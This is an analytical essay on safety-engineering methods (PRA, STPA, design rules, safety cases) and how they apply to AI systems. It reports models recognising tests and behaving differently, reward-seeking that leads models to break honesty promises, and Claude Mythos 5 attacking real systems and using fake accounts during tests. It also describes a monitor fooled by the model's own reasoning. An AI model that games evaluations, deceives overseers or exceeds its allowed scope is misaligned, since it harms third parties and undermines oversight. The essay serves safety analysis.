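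People may also use a safety improvement to get more performance. In a trial in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply. An analyst who calculated the brakes' benefit from stopping distances alone would have expected fewer accidents.

A PRA can encourage managers to reduce safety margins by estimating how much margin they have. Suppose a regulator allows a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and a plant's PRA gives 10⁻⁵. The owner uses this result to justify testing the equipment less and less often, until the estimate reaches 10⁻⁴. If the estimate was ten times too low all along, the plant started at the limit and is now ten times above it, and it would have been safer if nobody had calculated the margin.

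Staff can distort the data too. US nuclear inspectors use the term "preconditioning" for practices such as lubricating or exercising a valve just before its scheduled test, which can make it look more reliable than it would be in an emergency. The effect seems small for standby pumps, since their performance in unplanned use was in line with the estimates. The NRC could check this only because it had records of both tests and unplanned use.

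### A car that detected its own test

Unlike a preconditioned valve, some Volkswagen diesel cars adjusted themselves for a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car on a test stand. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

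More laboratory tests would not have helped. The measurements were accurate, and repeating them would only have made inspectors more confident in a number that didn't apply on the road. The statistical range around a failure rate accounts for chance variation between trials, but not for a difference from ordinary use that all the trials share.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit. European regulators later added road tests to their approval process.

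### AI models under test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated program, scores the model's outputs and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. A model that learns to do what its developers want will look identical to one that learns to get high scores, as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

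Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

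| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These were internal versions without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, so the figures are not failure rates for any product. But they show that a failure rate measured in one setting might not hold in another. An analyst who measured 9 per cent in a test where honesty seemed advantageous could underestimate the rate by a factor of almost ten in a setting where it didn't.

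The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They give a few hand-picked examples of this, including one in which the model wrote that it should side with users because the graders would reward it for doing so.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the same difficulty. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that models could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. UK AISI calls this an important limitation of its work, since a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour.

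During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). No harm resulted. Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the record. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of the runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

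UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

Test results alone can't show whether a model has become safer or just better at recognising tests. A model might misbehave 10 per cent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the testers will see a failure rate of 5 per cent. If the next version recognises 90 per cent of them, the rate will fall to 1 per cent. An analyst would record a fivefold improvement, although both versions misbehave 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use.

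Running more tests has the same weakness as it did for Volkswagen. Normally, 3,000 trials without a failure show that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. If the model recognised 99 per cent of those trials as tests, only 30 are evidence about ordinary use, and 30 clean trials show only that the failure probability is below about one in ten. The analyst probably won't know which 30 they were.

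The error could also go the other way, if a model misbehaves because it thinks nobody real will be hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake anywhere.

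Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Researchers can also look for signs inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite one such monitor, which detected awareness of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

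### How much of this is new

Most of the objection that people and systems react to being assessed is not specific to AI. Terrorists study the defences against them, companies use up their safety margins, and Volkswagen built cars to cheat emissions tests. If someone uses an AI model to plan a cyber attack, the attacker's choice of target poses the same problem that Brown and Cox described.

AI models may detect an assessment and adjust to it although nobody designed them to, which seems to be new for equipment. This makes them different in kind from a pump, or even a Volkswagen. Investigators could find the lines of Volkswagen's code that detected the emissions test, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model's developers may not know that it has learned to do something similar, and they have no such lines to look for.

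The difference is much smaller if the system being assessed includes its staff, as Leveson thinks it should. Pilots know when an examiner is in the cockpit, and airlines have never treated check-flight results as a failure rate for ordinary flights. Airlines also study data recorded on routine flights. An AI developer can likewise use records of ordinary use to estimate how often its model makes common mistakes, if somebody notices them.

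For a PRA of an AI system, a bad test result is still useful evidence, but a good one is much weaker evidence unless the testers can show that the model didn't recognise the test or that recognising it didn't change its behaviour. Records of ordinary use can supply some of the missing evidence, but they rarely include the most dangerous situations. Developers have to stage those, and a staged emergency is probably one of the easiest tests to recognise.

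## Hazard analysis without probabilities

An engineer who can't trust a failure rate can still ask what is supposed to keep a system safe and how that could stop working. Leveson built her alternative to PRA around these questions, without using probabilities. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is her theory of how accidents happen, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding possible accidents in advance.

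### Accidents as failures of control

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a team, a company or a computer program. It acts on something and uses feedback about the result to update its picture of what it controls, called a process model. Its job is to keep the system within limits, or constraints. Air traffic controllers, for example, have to keep planes a minimum distance apart. According to STAMP, an accident happens when the controllers don't enforce a constraint, and a broken part is only one possible reason for that.

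Another reason is that a process model is wrong. In 2012, a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not register the landing. The software's process model therefore still had the plane in the air, and the thrust reversers, which help a plane slow down, wouldn't deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual, so their process model was wrong too. They applied high engine power to stop faster, which pushed the plane forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas present this as an accident without a component failure.

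Thomas (2024) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in the same way. Spurious signals from the lander's legs led its computer to register a touchdown that had not happened, so it issued a command that would have been correct on the ground.

STAMP also treats managers and regulators as controllers. They act through budgets, rules and inspections, and they get feedback from reports and audits. This lets STAMP cover decisions that PRA analysts struggle to quantify. When the managers at Bhopal raised the alarm threshold, they removed feedback that the plant's operators needed. An analyst can point this out without estimating how much the change increased the chance of a leak.

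### The four steps

The Air Force system is a good case for trying out STPA. Its operator never opened the backup relief valve because a light wrongly showed that the first valve was open.

The analyst starts by listing losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system can't accept, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that the pressure exceeds what the tank can hold, which gives the constraint that the pressure must stay below that limit. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "valve sticks" as a hazard, because naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others later. They also exclude anything the designers can't control from the hazards. The engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but not a wind that blows towards the city.

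The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with an arrow for every command and every piece of feedback. The operator commands the valves, the valves act on the tank, and the lights and gauges give the operator feedback. Managers, who write the procedures and schedule the maintenance, appear above the operator.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the four types of unsafe control action, which for the command to open the second valve might be:

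1. The operator doesn't give the command when the first valve is stuck.
2. The operator gives it while somebody is working next to the outlet.
3. The operator gives it too late, after the pressure has passed the limit.
4. The operator closes the valve again too soon, before the pressure has fallen.

The last step is to write scenarios that explain why each of these might happen, or why a correct command might have no effect. For example, an operator might leave the second valve shut while the first is stuck because they think the first is open. The analyst then traces that belief to the light and asks what the light measures. This leads to a design requirement that the light show the valve's position.

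The PRA of this system missed the wiring mistake. An analyst using STPA has a better chance of finding it, because the method always requires examining feedback. But someone still has to check what the light is connected to instead of trusting its label.

### A test that reached the real internet

An AI example is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests built by an outside company. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), gives a misunderstanding between the two companies as the cause and says that neither knew about the open connection.

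The hazard is that a model under test acts on systems outside the exercise. The control structure has three controllers. Anthropic, the developer, controls the test company through the requirements they agree on and controls the model through the prompt. The test company controls the environment by configuring it, and the model controls programs inside the environment by giving them commands.

Each controller had some feedback. The model received responses from other systems, and the two companies had transcripts and network logs. But the companies didn't review these thoroughly enough, and nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

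| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Nobody stops the run when the model reaches the internet | Someone or something must watch every run and be able to end it |
| Given, and causes a hazard | The developer tells the model that it has no internet access when it does | The prompt must tell the model what it may do, without relying on claims about the environment |
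| Wrong time or order | The test company starts the run before anyone has checked the isolation | Someone must verify the isolation before every run |
| Wrong duration | The developer states the limits of the exercise once, at the start of a run that lasts many hours | The limits must stay in front of the model throughout |

The first three constraints closely match measures in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first report. It includes a request for testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it has reached must be part of the simulation.

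The last row is hypothetical, because the prompts in these tests set no limits. The evidence for it comes from a later experiment, where Anthropic replayed one of the runs from points near a harmful action and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A single instruction at the start of a run of 10 to 34 hours would probably have lost its effect long before the end.

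The fourth step, writing scenarios, matters most here because two explanations of the same behaviour can lead to different repairs. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. That is a false process model, and better information should correct it. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It had shown separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs from that model's run, one output at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as such. When researchers added more signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but continued about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet made it abandon its route.

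The model received the feedback but explained it away, so more feedback of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. A controller that discounts its feedback needs different training, or a second controller that can overrule it.

The second controller can have the same weakness. Anthropic tested whether one of its automated monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. Its input included the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. In STPA's terms, the monitor was getting some of its feedback from the model it was supposed to control. This suggests another constraint, that a monitor needs some evidence about the environment that doesn't come from the model.

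All this is much easier to draw after an accident. Beforehand, an analyst who believed the environment was sealed might have drawn no line from the model to the internet, and so had no reason to ask what would happen along it. Starting from the hazard helps somewhat, because somebody has to say what keeps the model inside the exercise and how anyone would know if that safeguard failed.

### STPA before an AI accident

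Mylius used STPA in advance on an imaginary AI system. In the scenario, a company uses an AI agent to help with its research but doesn't fully trust it, and the loss to avoid is the agent sending the company's secret code to outsiders. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (an argument that the system is acceptably safe) for the same setup, and Mylius checked it for omissions.

In one of the resulting scenarios, the security team spots an attempt to steal the code but delays the shutdown, because managers want an important project finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades the employee who checks its work that suspicious code is harmless. In a third, an ordinary bug prevents a command from fully clearing the agent's memory, and nobody has a way to check whether the memory was cleared.

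A fault tree could easily include the bug. The other two are closer to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where a safeguard existed on paper but commercial pressure had undermined it. The persuaded employee also shows why a diagram of control and feedback suits AI. The agent's output is the employee's feedback, so the agent, unlike a pump, can influence the person who is supposed to control it.

The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test of STPA. Mylius says other systematic methods might have found the same gaps. He recommends that AI companies try STPA on a real system, starting with one or two people and a single threat.

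Others had already argued for bringing these ideas to AI. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from Leveson's work and argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, because the harm also depends on where people use the system and on the institutions around it. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to a product that generates images from text. In FMEA, analysts go through a system's parts or steps and ask how each could fail. Both methods revealed social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to look for them.

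Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then adapted STPA into PHASE, a guideline for AI developers, in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). PHASE allows for three difficulties that a valve doesn't present: developers can't see how the model works, don't know everything it can do, and have to judge outputs far more complicated than "open" or "shut". They found that the method could detect sources of harm in both the development and the operation of an AI system. These studies show that people can use STPA on AI and get sensible results, but not that anyone has prevented an accident with it.

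### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with fault trees, event trees, failure-mode analysis and similar methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older method found and many more, and took less time and money. In some of these comparisons, they write, there had been an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause.

STPA's perfect record in comparisons is a reason to check who made them. In an early comparison, Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, applied STPA to TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. She judged her analysis more complete than an existing fault tree by the research organisation MITRE, which she considered first-rate. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a doctoral thesis that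 Leveson supervised, described the use of STPA up to then as ad hoc, with no rigorous procedures to guide it. The 2004 result may therefore reflect Leveson's skill as much as her method.

Her group also compared STPA with the official safety assessment of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. As Leveson describes it, the official assessment rated a loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. It covered only two protections, duplicate hardware and careful software development, and neither helps if the software's requirements are wrong. Using STPA, the group found realistic ways for the information to be lost and for the crew to misunderstand working instruments.

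Unlike the official assessment, STPA also covered the loss of communication that contributed to American fighters shooting down two Black Hawks in 1994. This was not a blind test, because Leveson had already written a chapter about that accident in her 2011 book.

The group's other example is more impressive. The group analysed the positioning system of a new naval vessel, but the operators relied on the official assessment instead and went ahead. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson says the accident "sounds like" one of the scenarios the group had identified using STPA. The strength of this evidence depends on how many scenarios there were and how specific they were, since a long enough list of vague ones would cover almost any collision.

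*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contains the best-designed comparison. About 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard assessment. They did not learn which flaws had shown up in service until afterwards. They found real flaws that professional teams using the standard methods had missed.

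This is good evidence that STPA can find things that other methods overlook, but weaker evidence that it is better overall. The comparison used flaws that the standard assessment had already missed, so it was more likely to reveal the older methods' blind spots than STPA's. The findings come from surveys of the participants, and one of the report's two authors helped write the STPA handbook. Most participants also thought that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what those problems were.

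Thomas also co-wrote the account of a trial at Google that Mylius cites as evidence that the method is affordable. In the trial, two engineers working part-time for five months found several defects. Catching these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

In at least one comparison from outside this circle, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and FMEA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two methods delivered similar results. One car system can't settle the matter, but the result conflicts with the idea that STPA always finds everything the other methods do and many more scenarios.

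More evidence may exist in company files. The FAA's participants said that a company has little reason to tell a regulator about a new method that works, because doing so would reveal problems the regulator would otherwise never have asked about.

### What depends on the analyst

PRA did poorly when seven teams assessed the same ammonia plant, and STPA should be tested the same way because it also relies heavily on judgment. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator and has limited success without one, and that learning the role usually takes years of leading large projects. They may be right, but this lets supporters of STPA blame anything it misses on an unqualified team, just as some defenders of PRA blame its every failure on bad PRA.

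STPA is also only partly complete. The four types of unsafe control action cover nearly every way that a command can go wrong, so an analyst who works through all four is unlikely to miss one. But this applies only to the commands in the diagram, and nothing guarantees that the diagram is complete. The scenarios in the last step are even more open-ended. *STPA Step 4* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Leveson herself says that no method outside mathematics can ensure completeness.

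Mylius argues that AI companies can't be highly confident that they've found all the significant risks unless they use a systematic method. That seems right, but using one isn't enough. At Moerdijk, STPA would have prompted an analyst to ask why the operators believed that the catalyst couldn't react with ethylbenzene. The answer would have been that tests had shown it, and the analyst would have found the problem only by going on to ask how old the tests were.

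### Choosing without likelihoods

An STPA can produce far more scenarios than anyone can afford to fix. Since each scenario traces back to a loss, an engineer can rank them by the severity of that loss, but the method doesn't rank them by likelihood. Two scenarios that could both kill a crew look equally urgent, even if one requires only a common mistake and the other a very unlikely coincidence.

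Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. Leveson thinks nobody can predict the likelihood with any accuracy. People tend to call an accident unlikely when they can't easily imagine how it would happen, and they stop looking once they have thought of one cause. She proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls, and suggests four grades, from strongest to weakest:

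1. The design can eliminate the cause.
2. The design can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the damage.
4. Only training and procedures stand in the way.

A designer can apply this approach before any hardware exists, and it treats software and people the same way as pumps. It would also have given the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* a lower rating, because the safeguard against sailing with open doors was a procedure.

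But the grades are a substitute for likelihood, and Leveson admits that they assume stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She considers this a better assumption than relying on old failure rates or inventing probabilities. However, the grades rate the strength of a control without accounting for how often it will be needed. A weak control against something that almost never happens may leave less risk than a fairly strong control against something that happens every day.

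Hazard analysis without probabilities can still involve numbers. Leveson's group once helped NASA compare hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Experts scored each way of reducing a hazard on cost, difficulty and effectiveness, with effectiveness rated from 1 to 4. A program then used weighted averages to combine these scores with the severity of the hazards into a single figure for each design's remaining risk. This method avoids failure rates, but its scores and weights are as much a matter of judgment as many of the probabilities in a PRA.

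Suppose an AI developer can afford only one of two equally priced safeguards for its tests. One is a set of machines with no physical route to the internet, which would eliminate accidental connections. The other is a live monitor that would catch some harmful actions whatever their cause. The isolated machines get Leveson's top grade and the monitor gets the third. But if accidental connections cause one serious incident in ten and the monitor would stop half of all incidents, the machines would prevent 10 per cent of incidents and the monitor 50 per cent. If the incidents are equally harmful, the machines are the better choice only when accidental connections cause more than half of them.

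The developer only needs to know which of the two shares is larger, not how many incidents to expect each year. That takes much less information than a PRA requires, and STPA's scenarios would help by showing what else could go wrong. But comparing the shares is still a judgment about probability, and a developer who buys the machines has made it even if nobody writes it down.

Some choices don't require estimates of likelihood. A developer can do without them when one safeguard prevents everything that the other does and costs no more, or when a repair is so cheap that nobody would hesitate, such as rewiring a light. A developer could also guard against the worst outcome however unlikely it is, but would then have no way to choose between two safeguards against equally bad outcomes.

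When a choice is expensive, the developer usually needs at least a rough idea of how often each safeguard would work. Anthropic began estimating this by running its monitor on the records of three incidents. The monitor would have flagged two of them, one only because the model had written down that it was causing harm. Three cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they provide some evidence of how often the monitor works, which a diagram of the control structure could not.

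## Design rules, layers of protection and safety cases

A regulator who doesn't trust a pump's failure rate can require the plant to have two pumps. Deterministic requirements like this one apply whatever the estimated probabilities are, and nuclear regulators had them before anyone had done a PRA of a reactor.

### Rules that ignore the odds

Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still do its job after any one component fails. The two pumps in the cooling example pass because either can do the job alone. They would also pass if each failed one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand. Errors in estimating failure rates therefore can't affect the result, but the criterion also doesn't distinguish reliable pumps from unreliable ones. And because it covers only one failure at a time, applying it wouldn't reveal that neglect might disable both pumps.

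Other rules require a plant to withstand a fixed set of accidents, called design basis accidents. In one, a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that the owner must show that emergency cooling would prevent core damage even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. US rules limit the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to about 1,200°C. The tubes melt at roughly 1,850°C but can turn brittle well below that. Engineers add a safety margin by assuming that the reactor starts in its worst state and the operators respond slowly, and the plant then either passes or fails.

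Rules like this are easy to enforce. In March 1979, the NRC learned that engineers had designed pipes at five reactors with a computer program that combined earthquake forces incorrectly. It ordered all five to shut down without having to show that an earthquake was likely.

Someone still has to judge probabilities when choosing which accidents to list. Touzet and colleagues describe design basis accidents as "credible" ones, and calling an accident incredible is a judgment about how likely it is. The plant at Fukushima could have met its requirement for 10.5-foot waves and still flooded. So deterministic analysis has the same completeness problem as PRA, and the problem is arguably harder to see, because a pass result has no "other" row for accidents left off the list.

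### Layers that don't fail together

Regulators also require defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each there in case the others fail. A reactor has metal tubes around the fuel, a thick steel vessel around the core, a containment building around the vessel, and emergency plans for the people outside.

Bhopal had five layers of protection, and all of them were out of operation. Layers are only as good as their independence, and multiplying their failure probabilities is risky because it relies on that independence too. The advantage of defence in depth is that a designer can make layers more independent without estimating β. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, the NRC told plants to separate the cables of backup systems from those of the systems they back up, such as with a wall that can resist fire for three hours.

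Layers also need regular tests, because one can fail unnoticed while the others hold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that month that it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, for eleven months. A plant that tests a standby pump every month would discover a failed one after about two weeks on average.

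### When a plant asks for a change

Plant owners often ask the NRC for permission to test equipment less often or take longer over repairs. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, sets five conditions for changes that an owner justifies with a PRA:

1. The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption or a new rule.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
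3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth condition depends directly on the PRA's numbers, and the guide spells out what "small" means.

| Estimated increase in core damage frequency | The NRC's usual position |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ a year | Will consider it, generally without needing the plant's total |
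| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ a year | Will consider it only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ a year | Will not normally consider it |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

Suppose the cooling plant were a reactor, and its owner asked to remove one of the two pumps to save money. With a beta factor of 0.1, the accident frequency with two pumps was 10⁻⁷ a year. With one pump it would be

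10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ a year.

The increase is 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is very small by the guide's standard. A regulator who looked only at the PRA might let the owner remove the backup. The other conditions would almost certainly prevent this, because without the backup the plant could not survive a single failure. If the pump actually fails one time in a hundred, keeping the backup prevents an increase ten times as large as the owner calculated.

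Looking at the increase instead of the total also avoids some errors in a PRA. If the analysts forgot an earthquake that would wreck the plant with or without the second pump, the omission lowers both estimates by the same amount and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The error doesn't cancel out if they forgot a flood that the second pump would have helped the plant survive.

An owner could still ask for ten changes in a row, each adding slightly less than 10⁻⁶. The guide tells owners to account for earlier changes, which should slow the gradual loss of margin that Rasmussen worried about but won't stop it if the PRA misses the same thing every time.

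### Five industries

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared nuclear power with four other fields and concluded that each combines deterministic and probabilistic elements.

| Field | Deterministic element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a fixed set of accidents | Core damage frequency |
| Aviation | An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off | Hazards rated by likelihood and severity |
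| Cybersecurity | Scores for how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulations of financial losses |
| Finance | Banks must survive a simulated recession | Estimates of the loss a bank will exceed on, say, only 5 per cent of days |
| Submarines | Tests and records must show that the hull meets its requirements | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

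The submarine programme, the US Navy's SUBSAFE, relies least on probabilities. It accepts only evidence that somebody can verify, and since nobody can verify a PRA, the Navy doesn't use one for certification. The Navy set up SUBSAFE after losing the USS *Thresher* with 129 people in 1963. It has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. That is an impressive record, although the programme aims only to keep water out of the hull and make sure that the boat can surface if water gets in.

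The comparison is good evidence that regulators rarely trust PRA on its own, as Apostolakis said of the NRC and NASA. It is weaker evidence for the claim in Touzet and colleagues' abstract that every field has deterministic *guarantees*. Companies use severity scores to decide which software flaws to repair first, but the scores don't guarantee anything. Passing a stress test shows only that a bank survived one hypothetical recession in a model. The other three fields have something like a guarantee, and all three deal with physical machines whose behaviour engineers can largely calculate.

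### Guarantees for AI

Touzet and colleagues infer that AI needs deterministic guarantees too. For some harms, they write, the probability "must be zero".

None of the five industries achieves that. A reactor can pass every design basis test and still have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, because the tests show only that the plant would survive the listed accidents. The comparison does support a more modest proposal, that AI developers should have to meet some rules regardless of their risk estimates.

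They also explain why even this is difficult. A general-purpose model has no short, stable list of credible accidents. It may find a way around a rule, and nobody can stage a real loss of control to test the safeguards. They argue that much of the problem arises because developers train these models instead of designing them from physical principles, and so have no blueprint. They call for more research on provably safe AI systems.

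However, a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and the lack of one was the original difficulty with learned models. A mathematician, human or AI, could prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but "never helps a terrorist" isn't yet precise enough for anyone to start proving.

But a deterministic requirement can apply to the model's surroundings, which people do design, rather than to the model itself. For instance, a regulator could require that no single mistake be able to connect a model under test to the internet. Checking this doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the model or estimating how often people make mistakes.

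Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would have failed that check, because one misconfiguration opened the connection. Anthropic had relied mainly on the settings of its sandbox, the closed test environment, and later said it shouldn't have depended on one layer of defence, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Anthropic has since moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks attempted escapes, ends the test and alerts a person.

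This makes the tests more like a plant with two pumps, but surviving any single failure is less reassuring when the danger is a capable model. Unlike a broken pump, a model that gets past one layer can then try to get past the next. The rule also suits only the testing stage, because customers buy models to connect them to the outside world.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Where no fixed rule fits, a regulator can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case for each installation.

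Each part of a safety case states a claim, gives an argument for it and cites evidence. Many safety engineers, including Bloomfield and Rushby, also want the writer to look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt each link. A small safety case for an isolated AI test might include these:

| Part | Example | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't affect outside systems | It might persuade an employee to run its code elsewhere |
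| Argument | It could reach them only through the network, and the network is closed | A server for software updates might provide another route |
| Evidence | The test company's configuration file | Somebody may have changed the settings since |

The developer has to respond to each doubt by adding evidence, changing the design, or leaving the doubt in the document as an admitted weakness, and none of these requires a total probability.

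Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims anyway, though Touzet and colleagues point out that this is demanding. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95 per cent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

Leveson objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She thinks they would do better to try to show that it is *unsafe*. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases often replace an untestable claim with a similar, testable one. For example, "this model won't sabotage its developer" becomes "this model didn't sabotage its developer in our tests", and a reader may forget that the two are different.

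The worst known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot pipe. The people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, the contractor, left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the result without checking it properly.

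This is almost exactly what Leveson describes. Defenders of safety cases can reply that this one was bad, as PRA specialists do about bad PRAs. The reply is somewhat better here, because a reader who went through the hazards could have counted the open ones before the crash. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases".

In principle, searching for defeaters makes Leveson's remedy part of the method. But the people who wrote the argument usually do the searching, and they can list many weak doubts and answer every one. Much therefore depends on whether someone else reads the document and wants to find faults in it.

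### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on aims their developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. Others concern how well Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. The report also lists limitations and raises the overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is noted.

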